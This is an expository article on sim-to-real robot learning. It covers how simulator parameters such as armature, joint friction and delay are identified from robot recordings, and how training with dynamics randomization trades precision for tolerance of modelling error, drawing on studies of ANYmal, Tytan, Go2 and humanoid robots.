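# Simulator calibration and robustness training in sim-to-real robot learning

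## What a simulator must get right for a policy to transfer

In sim-to-real robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller in a physics simulator and then run it on the physical robot. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network that maps sensor readings to commands. Researchers have used the method for walking robots, robot hands and arms, and racing drones. A policy often works worse on the robot than in simulation, and sometimes fails outright, because the simulator has some physical property of the robot wrong. Engineers can measure the robot and correct the simulator, or they can train the policy in many different simulators so that an error in any one of them matters less. It matters in practice how far this varied training can replace measurement, because measurement takes work on each robot and making a policy tolerant of errors can reduce its performance.

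Policies are trained in simulation because reinforcement learning requires so much practice. It works by trial and error. The policy acts, the simulator returns the robot's next state and a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation and many falls.

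In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) train two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in simulation. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot run at once on one graphics card. Each copy receives a target velocity, which changes every 10 seconds and is zero a fifth of the time so that the robot also learns to stand still. The reward has fewer than ten terms. It rises when the robot matches the target velocity and stays upright, and falls for a tilted torso, crossed feet or jerky commands. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds and ends early if any part other than a foot touches the ground. After about 15 minutes, the team copies the policy to the real robots and runs it with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

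### From a command to a movement

A policy of this kind outputs a target angle for each joint rather than setting motor currents. In the four-legged robots described in *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025), the network receives 48 numbers, including the joint angles and speeds, the body's velocity and tilt, the user's command and the network's own previous output. It returns an offset for each joint, which is added to the joint's angle in a default posture to give the target angle.

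A low-level loop called the PD controller then turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p(\hat q - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $\hat q$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot q$ the joint's speed. The stiffness gain $k_p$ acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the damping gain $k_d$ resists motion. The loop runs much faster than the policy. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, the loop runs 1,000 times a second and the policy 50 times, so the loop computes 20 successive torques from each target angle.

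Tytan is a 52 kg quadruped from ETH Zurich. If one of its hip joints is at rest and the target angle is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) ahead, the PD controller requests 12 newton-metres of torque, given the stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian that Bjelonic and colleagues use for walking. The gearbox multiplies the motor's torque by 5.6, so the motor must produce about 2.1 newton-metres. At 0.59 newton-metres per ampere, this requires a current of about 3.6 amperes. Some of the torque is lost to friction, and the rest accelerates the rotor, gears and leg. The angle sensor then measures the joint's new position, which the PD controller uses to compute the next torque.

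The electrical half of this chain can be close to ideal. On a Tytan hip drive, Bjelonic and colleagues measured at most 5 degrees of phase lag between commanded and delivered motor torque up to 25 hertz, the fastest oscillation that a policy running at 50 hertz can command. Most simulators assume that every motor tracks commands this well. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that other drives add time lags, dead zones, backlash (play between gear teeth), and filters and current limits hidden in the manufacturer's closed firmware.

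### The equation of one joint

Leaving aside gravity and contact with the ground, a single joint obeys

$$I_a\,\ddot q + d\,\dot q = \tau_m - \tau_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q)$$

where the motor torque $\tau_m$ comes from the PD formula above, except that the target angle in it is the one sent a time $T_d$ earlier. This is in essence the equation that Bjelonic and colleagues fit to their robots, with the sign of the friction written out. They also allow for a constant offset in each angle sensor and for the limit on motor torque.

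$I_a$ is the inertia that the motor has to accelerate. Much of it can be armature, the inertia of the motor's rotor as it appears at the joint after gearing. For a gear ratio $N$, the armature equals the rotor's inertia times $N^2$, because the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint and the gearbox multiplies the rotor's resistance by $N$, just as it multiplies the motor's torque. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) uses servos with ratios of 99 and 501.9. These ratios multiply the rotor inertia by about 9,800 and 252,000, making the motor-side inertia orders of magnitude larger than everything else at the joint. Leaving armature out can also make simulated joints vibrate at high frequency. NVIDIA's *Tips* for Isaac Sim lists this omission as one of two usual causes of such vibration, the other being too coarse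 a time step.

The term $d\,\dot q$ is viscous friction, which grows in proportion to joint speed. On ANYmal, a 53 kg quadruped with high gear ratios, Bjelonic and colleagues fitted a coefficient $d$ of about 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The PD controller's damping gain was only 0.6, so a simulated joint without viscous friction would have about a ninth of the real joint's damping and would keep oscillating well after the real one had settled.

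Coulomb friction, $\tau_c$, has a constant size and opposes motion, so it changes sign whenever the joint reverses. Static friction is the torque the motor must exceed to move a joint at rest. The equation has no term for it, though some simulators model it. According to *Articulations*, the manual page on jointed bodies for NVIDIA's physics engine, the engine checks whether static friction alone could bring the joint to rest. If so, it holds the joint there. Otherwise, it applies the Coulomb and viscous terms.

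The delay $T_d$ is the time between a command and its effect. The fitted delay was 7.5 milliseconds for both ANYmal and Tytan, more than a third of the interval between policy commands. A joint moving at ANYmal's top speed of 8.5 radians per second turns more than 3.5 degrees in that time.

Yamamori and colleagues condense the errors in inertia and damping into one ratio. Divide the real joint's response to torque by the simulated joint's, and the result is

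$$\frac{I_{\text{sim}}\,s + D}{J_{\text{real}}\,s + d_{\text{real}}}$$

with $I_{\text{sim}}$ and $D$ the simulated inertia and damping, $J_{\text{real}}$ and $d_{\text{real}}$ the real ones, and $s$ standing for the frequency of the motion. A perfect simulator would give 1 throughout. For slow motion the ratio approaches $D/d_{\text{real}}$, so errors in damping dominate, and for fast motion it approaches $I_{\text{sim}}/J_{\text{real}}$, so errors in inertia do. Coulomb friction does not fit into the ratio, because it is not proportional to speed or acceleration, and the authors treat it as a separate disturbance.

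Most of these numbers are missing from the file that describes the robot to the simulator. The common format is URDF, a text file that lists the robot's rigid parts, called links, and the joints between them. Each simulated link must have a mass and an inertia, which design software can supply. Joint friction and damping are optional, and both default to zero, according to ROS's tutorial *Adding physical and collision properties*. The format has no other fields for joint dynamics, so it has no place for armature or delay. Teams add the missing values themselves. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1, computes each joint's armature from rotor inertia and gear ratio and adds it to the simulation model, along with torque and speed limits taken from measured motor curves.

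The values in the file can also be wrong. Bjelonic and colleagues swung Tytan's thigh as a pendulum and measured an inertia of 0.079 ± 0.032 kg m², while the design drawings gave 0.023. Errors like this end up in the fitted armature. At one hip joint, the fitted value was about four times what the rotor and firmware could account for, so a fitted armature often includes both the rotor's inertia and other inertia missing from the model.

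### The reality gap and the remedies for it

The reality gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real robot respond to the same commands. Aljalbout and colleagues define its dynamic part as the average discrepancy between the simulated and the real next state, over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. They distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and on the real robot. In their view, replicating the real dynamics exactly is not achievable, but it is also unnecessary because a policy that is robust to the differences can still transfer.

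*Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of PD gains, found that the gain settings with the smallest modelling error tended to transfer worse when a policy gave the commands. The paper suggests that stiff, heavily damped joints may amplify the remaining error because they respond to small deviations with large torques. A close fit to recorded motion is therefore good evidence that the simulator is accurate, but weaker evidence that a policy will transfer.

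Some of the gap between simulation and reality lies outside the joints. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes errors in the dynamics, errors in sensor readings, situations that training never covered, and simulated successes that would not count as successes in reality. An error in the dynamics may be a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism. For example, setting friction too low can produce commands too weak to get the robot moving (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, 2021). A missing mechanism leads to structural error, a mismatch that no setting of the simulator's existing parameters can remove.

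System identification, or calibration, means estimating the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot. The engineer commands an excitation, a motion chosen so that the parameters can be estimated from the recorded data, and then searches for the values that make the simulator reproduce that data. Bjelonic and colleagues, who call their version PACE, used about 20 seconds of data per robot, recorded with the legs swinging freely in the air.

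Dynamics randomization trains one policy to work across a range of physical parameters, leaving the true values unknown. The simulator draws the parameters at random for each training episode, and training maximizes the average score over the draws. This tends to make the policy conservative, meaning that it gives up speed, precision or efficiency to remain safe across many possible robots. A policy with memory can recover some of the lost performance by inferring the robot's properties from its recent motion, which is known as implicit identification.

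Another way to make the simulated and real joints match is to change the robot instead of the simulator. Yamamori and colleagues keep the simulator's simple joint equation and give each real motor a feedback controller that makes it follow that equation, as far as the motor's speed and torque limits allow.

### Randomizing the robot and randomizing the task

Papers on this subject use "domain randomization" for two different things, varying the robot's own dynamics (its masses, armature, joint friction, motor strength and delays) and varying the task (ground friction, terrain shape and pushes to the robot). As a rough test, a quantity belongs to the robot's dynamics if it would stay nearly the same when the robot walked into another building, as joint damping would.

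The distinction matters most when a study reports success without randomization. Bjelonic and colleagues state that they use no dynamics randomization, but they do randomize pushes, ground friction and terrain, including slopes, boxes and stairs. This is consistent, since measuring a motor can't show how slippery the next floor will be. But training against pushes may also make a policy more tolerant of modelling errors, because learning to recover from a shove is also practice for recovering from a leg that lands late. Their result therefore supports the claim that calibration can replace dynamics randomization, but not the broader claim that a calibrated simulator needs no randomization at all.

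Other studies combine the two. For walking, Seo and colleagues group pushes, command delay, PD gains, mass, centre of mass and friction as a single set of techniques, and also train on rough ground. "Friction" in such a list can refer to the joints or to the floor, which belong to different categories. Bao and colleagues separate dynamics parameters from environmental conditions, but they count actuator delay as a dynamics parameter and latency as an environmental condition. Readers comparing two papers therefore have to check the lists item by item.

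### Three senses of "needed"

Precise simulator calibration might be necessary for a robot to work at all, for it to perform at its best, or for an engineer to choose sensible randomization ranges. These are separate questions, but people often cite evidence about one as if it answered the others.

A policy trained with neither calibration nor dynamics randomization can fail at an ordinary walking pace. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for the ANYmal robot with identical rewards and no dynamics randomization: one on the bare URDF model, one with a neural network trained to imitate the real actuators, and one with PACE's fitted parameters. When commanded to walk forward at 1 metre per second, the robot with the URDF-only policy lost its gait within about 3 seconds and a safety crane caught it, although the same policy could turn the robot on the spot. With either of the other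 two policies, the robot walked at about 0.85 metres per second. The test did not include a policy trained on the bare model with wide dynamics randomization, so it does not show whether randomization alone would have prevented the failure. An older result suggests that it might not have. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe a 2018 study by Tan and colleagues in which dynamics randomization alone was not enough for a quadruped, and transfer succeeded only after the researchers improved the actuator model.

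Best performance is a more demanding standard. Bjelonic and colleagues report that ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy it uses per unit of weight and distance, fell from 1.86 to 1.27. They credit precise calibration, which let them drop dynamics randomization and so allowed a gait with straighter knees. That is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the saving came from calibration, because the comparison was with an older version of the robot running an earlier controller, and the new policy's reward was also based on the motor's actual energy losses.

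The need for sensible ranges is easier to overlook because it applies even to engineers who plan to rely on randomization. Ranges that are too narrow exclude the real robot's parameter values, while ranges that are too wide make the policy conservative or the training unworkable. Bao and colleagues describe identification as producing both a best estimate of each parameter and an uncertainty that can set the randomization range. Without any measurement, the range may be centred on the wrong value. For example, ANYmal's joint damping is near 5, but the URDF default is 0, and a range of plus or minus 30 percent around zero contains only zero. A rough measurement can be enough, provided the true value lies inside its error bars.

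## How simulator parameters are estimated from robot data

Engineers estimate a joint's inertia, friction and delay from recordings of the robot in motion. If the motors report their currents, engineers can convert the currents to torques and solve the equation of motion for the unknown parameters. If the robot records only joint angles, engineers can send the same commands to the robot and to a simulator, then adjust the simulator until the two move alike. This second approach, called trajectory matching, has become practical because one graphics card can now run thousands of simulations at once. PACE, a procedure Bjelonic and colleagues developed for legged robots, uses trajectory matching.

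### Recording a motion and replaying it

The engineers first suspend the robot with its body fixed in place and its legs free to swing, because the parameters are harder to estimate when the robot stands on the ground. On a standing ANYmal, the mass of the body gives the leg joints an effective inertia 10 to 100 times that of the legs and motors, so an error in rotor inertia would barely affect the simulated motion. The ground would also exert unmeasured forces on the feet.

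Each joint then follows a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, for 20 to 60 seconds. The chirp should ideally reach 25 hertz, the limit for a policy that runs 50 times a second. A suspended robot may not tolerate that much shaking, and Bjelonic and colleagues stopped at 8 hertz on Tytan and 2 hertz on ANYmal. They recommend reaching at least twice the highest frequency in the robot's gait, which is about 1 hertz when these robots walk at 1 metre per second. Joint angle sensors record the motion 400 times a second.

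The simulator replays the recorded commands on 4,096 copies of the robot. Each copy has a different guess at the parameters: armature, viscous friction, Coulomb friction and angle-sensor offset for every joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. A robot with $n$ joints therefore has $4n+1$ unknowns, or 49 for a quadruped with 12 joints. The score of a guess $p$ is the mean squared difference between the real and simulated joint angles over the $k$ recorded time steps:

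$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2$$

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches for the guess with the lowest score. It draws guesses from a bell-shaped distribution over all 49 parameters. After each replay, it moves the distribution's centre towards the best guesses and stretches the distribution in their direction. For example, if the best guesses combined high inertia with low friction, the next round will contain more guesses that do. CMA-ES uses only the scores, so it doesn't need a differentiable simulator. The fit takes 10 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card.

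The same method works for robot arms. *REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark for manipulation policies, minimizes the same squared error over 14 friction and armature parameters. UWLab's *Sim2Real* guide applies PACE to two industrial arms, the UR5e and UR7e. It then continues training an existing policy while gradually shifting the simulated dynamics towards the fitted values, because policies learn poorly when joint friction is high from the start.

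### What a recording can reveal

The choice of motion matters because each parameter affects some motions more than others. In an oscillation of fixed size, the torque needed to overcome inertia grows with the square of the frequency, while the torque needed to overcome viscous friction grows in proportion to it. Coulomb friction is constant, so its share of the torque is largest in slow motion. In ANYmal's recording, for example, the fitted viscous friction of about 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian requires a torque of about 63 newton-metres per radian of swing at 2 hertz, while the fitted armatures, all below 0.1 kg m², require at most 16. The recording therefore constrains ANYmal's damping better than its armature.

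The PD gains also affect how much can be learned from the recording. A stiffer joint resonates at a higher frequency, and the balance between inertia, damping and stiffness is clearest in the data near resonance. With a load that brings total inertia to 0.063 kg m², a Tytan hip motor resonates near 5 hertz at a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian and near 10 hertz at 250. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore recommend low gains, which keep the resonance within the chirp's frequency range.

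Some combinations of parameters look identical in any recording of joint angles. With the PD formula written out, and leaving aside delay and sensor offset, the joint equation is

$$I_a\ddot q + d\,\dot q + \tau_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q) = k_p(\hat q - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Doubling $I_a$, $d$, $\tau_c$, $k_p$ and $k_d$ doubles both sides of the equation, so the joint moves the same way. A heavy joint with a strong controller is therefore indistinguishable from a light joint with a weak one, provided neither reaches its torque limit. Bjelonic and colleagues point out this ambiguity for inertia, damping and the two gains; for it to hold, Coulomb friction must scale with them. It is also impossible to separate $d$ from $k_d$, because only their sum affects the motion.

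PACE avoids the problem by treating the gains as known. *X2Real* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, instead fits only the gains and recommends against fitting quantities together when the data cannot separate them. With either method, an error in the fixed values causes errors in the fitted ones. If the real motors deliver 10 percent less torque than the nominal gains imply, PACE will overestimate inertia and friction by about 11 percent. The simulated joint will still follow commands correctly, but it will move too little when something pushes on it.

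### Separating one parameter from another

Even when a unique answer exists, a poor choice of motion can make it hard to find. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, demonstrate this with a mass that moves along a line:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta u_t - \phi\,\dot x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $u_t$ is the applied force, $\theta$ determines how far a given force moves the mass, and $\phi$ is the damping. If the estimate $\hat\phi$ is wrong, the best-fitting $\hat\theta$ is wrong too. On average, its error equals the error in $\hat\phi$ multiplied by the fraction

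$$\Big(\sum_t \dot x_t\,u_t\Big) \Big/ \Big(\sum_t u_t^2\Big)$$

If the fraction is 0.8, overestimating the damping by 0.1 raises the estimate of $\theta$ by 0.08, and the two errors largely cancel in the predicted motion. A steady push makes the fraction large because force and speed stay high together. Alternating strong pushes with coasting makes it small because the mass slows under damping alone while coasting and has little speed for damping to act on at the start of a push.

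Shin and colleagues fitted both kinds of recording with CMA-ES, and in each case the simulator matched the recording almost to within the noise. However, only the alternating pushes yielded the correct parameters, and only those parameters accurately predicted a new motion. A small matching error is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right, and checking them against a recording left out of the fit is a better test.

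For robots with dozens of parameters, the team automates the choice of motion. It scores a proposed motion by how much of each parameter's effect could not be reproduced by adjusting the other parameters. The motion lasts 10 seconds and has five segments, and each parameter is scored only on the segment that isolates it best. The total score is the sum of the logarithms of these values, so it drops sharply if no segment isolates a given parameter. Earlier work on identification by active exploration, such as *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), instead minimizes the combined uncertainty of all parameters.

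In simulation, where the true values are known, the new motions reduced the average error for 68 parameters of the Unitree G1 humanoid to 1.3 percent of the search range, compared with 3.7 percent for the earlier method and 10.5 percent for ordinary walking commands. For the Unitree Go2 quadruped, the corresponding errors were 7.3, 10.3 and 11.2 percent, and joint friction was the hardest to estimate, with an error of 11 percent even with the new motions. In these tests, the simulated "real" robot obeyed the same equations as the simulator, so only the parameter values could be wrong. The advantage was smaller on a real Booster K1 humanoid, where the new motions cut prediction error on unseen recordings by 14.4 percent compared with the original model, and ordinary walking commands cut it by 11.9 percent. Shin and colleagues report only limited improvement in control on the real robot.

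Some parameters cannot be determined whatever the motion. For example, turning an arm's first joint about a vertical axis reveals only the total inertia about that axis, not the link's mass. In general, only certain combinations of masses, centres of mass and link inertias are identifiable, and the arrangement of the joints determines which ones, according to *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026). On cheap hardware, delay and play in the gears also keep the arm from executing a carefully optimized motion, so the paper uses simple motions of one or two neighbouring joints.

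Engineers can use measured motor currents to isolate a robot's parameters in stages. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate these parameters for a two-armed robot with seven joints per arm. Each arm has 98 unknowns, too many to recover uniquely from a single fit. The team first turns each joint at 20 constant speeds in both directions. At constant speed the joint's inertia requires no torque, so subtracting the backward torque from the forward torque at the same position cancels gravity and leaves friction. The team then estimates the armature from oscillations at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz. Finally, it moves all seven joints together for about 100 seconds and uses the data to estimate the link inertias, with friction and armature held fixed.

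The fitted armatures of corresponding joints on the two arms agree to within about 3 percent, but the fitted Coulomb friction values differ by up to 32 percent. Armature depends mostly on the design, so the agreement is reassuring. The friction may really differ between the arms, or the method may estimate it less reliably. Either way, copying friction values from one arm to the other would be risky.

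### What the fitted numbers mean

A fitted parameter can be useful even if it differs from the true physical value. To test how closely their fitted values matched the true ones, Bjelonic and colleagues bolted a single Tytan hip motor to a frame and attached a half-kilogram weight at known distances from the shaft, so they could calculate the true inertia, which ranged from 0.017 to 0.063 kg m². The fitted inertia was within 2 percent of the true value for the bare motor, 6 percent with the mounting arm attached and 15 percent with the weight added. They did not check the fitted friction and damping against separate measurements, so the test supports only the inertia estimates.

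The motor's built-in friction compensation was switched off for these results. With it on, every inertia estimate was 0.008 kg m² higher, as if the compensation had added half the motor's own inertia. The firmware therefore needs to run in the same mode during identification and when the robot is used.

The fit on the whole robot gave an armature of 0.106 kg m² at Tytan's hip, about four times the 0.025 that the motor and firmware account for. Most of the excess seems to come from the thigh. The extra thigh inertia found in the pendulum test adds 0.056. The thigh's centre of mass was also 3 centimetres farther from the hip than in the design drawings, which adds another 0.021. The total is 0.102, close to the fitted value, although the pendulum measurement is imprecise.

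The fit had put the thigh's missing inertia into the armature because no other fitted parameter could account for it. This hardly matters when the body is fixed in the air, but it can matter when the robot walks, because armature resists only changes in the joint angle, while a heavy thigh also resists moving with the body as it rotates.

Fitted values can also compensate for the simulator's own approximations. *Tune to Learn* ran the real controller 1,000 times a second but the simulated physics only 100 times, and relied on the fit to reduce the resulting mismatch. It fitted armature and friction separately for each of 49 gain settings. *RoboColiseum* (2026), which estimates arm parameters in stages much as Yang and colleagues do, calls its result "effective armature" and does not present it as the rotor's true inertia. Fitted values may therefore need refitting when the time step or physics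 engine changes.

### From a better fit to a better policy

PACE's fitted parameters remain accurate beyond the recording used to fit them. With parameters fitted at a stiffness of 60, the simulator also reproduced Tytan's motion at 145. On Minimal, a 4 kg quadruped, the fitted simulator followed random jumps in the target angle as well as chirps. On ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with an actuator network, the neural motor model mentioned earlier. In the air, the network's prediction for one hip joint was off by about 5 degrees, and PACE came closer to the real motion. PACE needed 20 seconds of joint angles, while the original 2019 version of the network needed about four minutes of recordings with torque sensors.

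Although PACE fit more closely than the network, ANYmal walked no faster with it. These policies needed some motor model, but beyond a certain accuracy the remaining error no longer limited speed in this test. The team argues that replacing the motor model would take heavy randomization, and more of it at higher step frequencies, but they trained no randomized policy to test this.

The reported 32 percent energy saving is also weak evidence for calibration on its own. The robot version, controller and reward all differed, and the new ANYmal walked faster, at 0.85 metres per second against 0.74. Its computers and motor electronics draw power all the time, so walking faster reduces the energy they use per metre, whatever the gait.

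### Fitting by gradients

CMA-ES finds the direction to search only by testing many guesses. A differentiable simulator can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the predicted motion, so an optimizer can use these gradients to adjust the parameters directly. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) do this with MJX, a differentiable version of the MuJoCo physics engine. They attached a bar of known mass and size to a servo with a 210:1 gearbox and recorded the servo following random mixtures of sine waves.

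The fitting procedure divides the recording into overlapping pieces of three time steps, or 6 milliseconds, and restarts the simulator from the measured state at the beginning of each piece, because small errors accumulate over a long simulation. It counts only position errors, since the velocity signal is noisy.

The team tested several models on a separate 10-second recording. The baseline was a neural network trained on torque measurements from a motor test stand.

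| Model of the servo | Fitted to | Mean position error (milliradians) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Test-stand torque | 14.20 |
| Two PD gains and armature, by evolutionary search | Recorded motion | 8.73 |
| Two PD gains and armature, by gradients | Recorded motion | 8.73 |
| Neural network, by gradients | Recorded motion | 7.54 |

Fitting to recorded motion nearly halved the error, from 14.20 to 7.54 milliradians (0.81 to 0.43 degrees). Evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, reached 8.73 milliradians in the same time, about a minute and a half, so most of the improvement came from the data. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because the test stand measured only steady speeds and the team limited the load after repeatedly breaking shafts. Gradients became important for the network, whose 1,217 weights made evolutionary search impractical.

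Kovalev and colleagues fit the gains and armature together. This fit would be ambiguous for an unloaded joint, but the bar removes the ambiguity because its known inertia stays fixed when the other quantities scale. In 25 runs from different starting points, the optimizer found almost the same values.

The team then fitted armature, friction and damping for miniPi, a small walking robot, and trained one policy with these values and another with the simulator's defaults. Over ten 7-second runs, the robot travelled an average of 1.64 metres with the calibrated policy and 1.12 metres with the default one. It also veered off course by 27 degrees instead of 109. If the commanded speed was 0.4 metres per second, the maximum used in training, perfect tracking would have covered 2.8 metres, so even the calibrated policy fell well short. Like the ANYmal test, this experiment shows that calibrating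 the parameters is better than leaving them at their defaults. Neither policy was trained with randomization, so the experiment cannot show whether randomization would have worked as well as calibration.

### Matching distributions of sensor readings

Comparing real and simulated trajectories moment by moment works well for a suspended robot or a motor on a table. Walking is harder because a slight difference in one footstep changes the next, so the trajectories soon diverge even if the simulator is nearly right. Engineers can frequently restart the simulation from the real robot's state, but this requires measuring the body's position and velocity, usually with a motion-capture system.

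*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) avoids this by ignoring the order of the readings. Dao and Fern collect every angle a joint takes over many runs, sort the angles from smallest to largest, and do the same in simulation. The average difference between the two sorted lists is the Wasserstein distance for that joint. If the real angles are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 radians and the simulated ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the sorted lists differ by 0.1 throughout, so the distance is 0.1. The method repeats the calculation for joint velocities and the policy's commands, rescales them so that each counts about equally, and uses CMA-ES to minimize the total.

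Sorting discards timing information, so two joints could move in step on the robot and out of step in simulation, yet produce the same sorted lists in both. Dao and Fern argue that such relationships between joints depend mainly on the robot's build, its controller and its foot contacts, and change little with the parameters they adjust. Velocities restore some of the lost timing information.

The method was tested on a simulated Go2 with six known friction and armature values. With clean data, both distribution matching and direct trajectory matching recovered the values almost exactly. When strong random torques were added and the recordings were shifted by up to a tenth of a second, the average error rose to 18.7 percent for distribution matching and 86.3 percent for direct matching of the same sensor readings. Much of the second figure comes from one badly wrong friction estimate. Without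 that parameter, the errors are about 13 and 31 percent. Even with perfect knowledge of the body's motion, direct matching had an average error of 37.8 percent over all six parameters.

The researchers tied a spring across one rear leg of a real Go2 and recorded just over four minutes of data in 64 four-second runs. Friction and armature parameters cannot represent a spring, so they fitted a small neural network that adds a correction to the joint's torque. Before the correction, the robot was up to 2 metres off target after 4 seconds and could not walk sideways in one direction. After further training in the corrected simulator, it could follow every command tested and was off by about half a metre at most. The method also helped an unmodified Go2 walk on its hind legs, reducing its largest position error from 1.2 metres to about 0.25, although the robot became less accurate when turning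 in one direction.

Training for these policies already randomized body mass, PD gains and floor friction, so calibration improved on a policy with some randomization, which is more informative than a comparison with an uncorrected simulator alone. But training did not randomize joint friction or armature, and the authors did not test whether extra training in the original simulator would also have helped.

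The method also needs a policy that already works fairly well. When Dao and Fern tried it on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards, they had no recordings of successful backward walking to match. The fitted simulator did not reproduce the falls, and policies trained in it failed in the same way as before. PACE can be used before the robot has taken a step because it needs only recordings of the legs swinging in the air, but these contain no information about contact with the ground.

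## How training across random parameters produces tolerance of error

Dynamics randomization needs no recordings of the robot, but the resulting policy often performs worse on a particular robot than one trained specifically for it. A one-line controller shows where this loss comes from and how accurate a measurement must be to avoid it.

### The objective and the training loop

Let $\xi$ stand for a full set of simulator parameters, such as masses, armatures, joint damping and delay. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the average total reward that a policy with network weights $\theta$ collects in a simulator with those parameters. Ordinary training fixes $\xi$ and maximizes $J(\theta,\xi)$. Randomized training maximizes the average over a distribution $p(\xi)$ that the engineer chooses:

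$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

According to Muratore and colleagues, the vast majority of methods draw each parameter independently, for example from a uniform or normal distribution.

Training approximates the average by sampling parameters, which the simulator holds fixed for each episode. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a baseline walking policy for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, with randomized parameters. They scale link masses and armatures by factors of 0.6 to 1.4 and motor strength by 0.8 to 1.2. They also add up to 2.9 newton-metre-seconds per radian of joint damping and up to 10 milliseconds of delay. The simulator runs 4,096 robots at once. The algorithm pools their samples and updates the policy's weights after every 24 commands per robot, or about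 a fifth of a second of walking. The 10,000 updates use about 91 days of simulated robot time.

Each update pools samples from many different robots, so a change to the weights tends to last only if it helps on average across them. The policy does not receive $\xi$ as an input, so unless it has memory, it must give the same command to a strong robot and a weak one when their sensor readings match.

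### How policies exploit a single simulator

Ordinary training is the special case in which $p(\xi)$ puts all its weight on one nominal model. The algorithm then favours the policy that scores highest in that model. Because a policy can gain reward from the model's errors as easily as from its accurate parts, the simulated score is too high. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure of this excess, the simulation optimization bias, which is always positive but shrinks on average as training includes more parameter sets.

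Roboticists faced the problem long before deep learning. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks to steer the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. Some networks had to avoid obstacles and others had to find a lamp. The team ran the simulator with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the robot, or with twice that level.

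One network that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the simulated arena indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted out of this pattern and hit objects on the side where the network ignored its sensors. Too much simulated noise also caused problems. A lamp-seeking network from the double-noise simulator relied on random jolts to push both light sensors over a threshold at once. On the less noisy real robot, it mostly jittered from side to side.

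The team scored how closely each real behaviour matched the simulated one, out of ten. For obstacle avoidance, the average was 8.0 with measured noise, 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double the measured noise. The lamp task gave a similar pattern. Because the scores are subjective and cover five networks per condition, the two failures are more informative than the averages.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, explained the second failure. The extra noise had been present in every trial, so evolution could come to depend on it. He proposed varying the simulator between trials instead, as dynamics randomization now does between episodes. Features the simulator models roughly should vary by about as much as the modeller thinks they may be wrong. Features with no counterpart in reality should vary so much that a successful controller has to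 ignore them.

Jakobi tested this on a Khepera robot that had to remember which side of a corridor a light had shone from and turn that way at a T-junction. His simulator had no T-junction and instead moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into the middle of another. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so he randomized the sensor readings from that stretch of wall, along with the corridors' width and length. Controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulation also worked robustly in the real maze.

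*Ensemble-CIO* (Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov, 2015) applied the idea to a small humanoid, the Darwin-OP, using an optimizer to plan a few steps of walking in advance instead of training a policy. The optimizer looked for one sequence of target joint angles that would work on ten versions of the robot with different limb masses, centres of mass and ground contact points. Plans made for the nominal model alone often kept the robot upright, but it shuffled in place. With the ten-model plans and additional feedback, the success rate was 90 percent for walking forward, 95 percent for walking sideways and 80 percent for turning, over 20 trials each, counting any trial without a fall as a success.

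The ten-model plans were more cautious. The robot took smaller steps, lifted its feet higher and landed flat-footed instead of rolling from heel to toe. This early work also combined randomization with calibration. Mordatch and colleagues did not vary the motor parameters because they had carefully identified the parameters of one motor and the robot used the same type at every joint.

### Why averaging makes a controller cautious

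Suppose a controller has only one adjustable number, $k$. For an error $x$, such as a joint's distance from its target, it applies the command $u=-kx$. This changes the error to $x+bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the actuator, so after one step the error is $(1-bk)x$. An engineer who knows $b$ can set $k=1/b$ and remove the whole error in one step.

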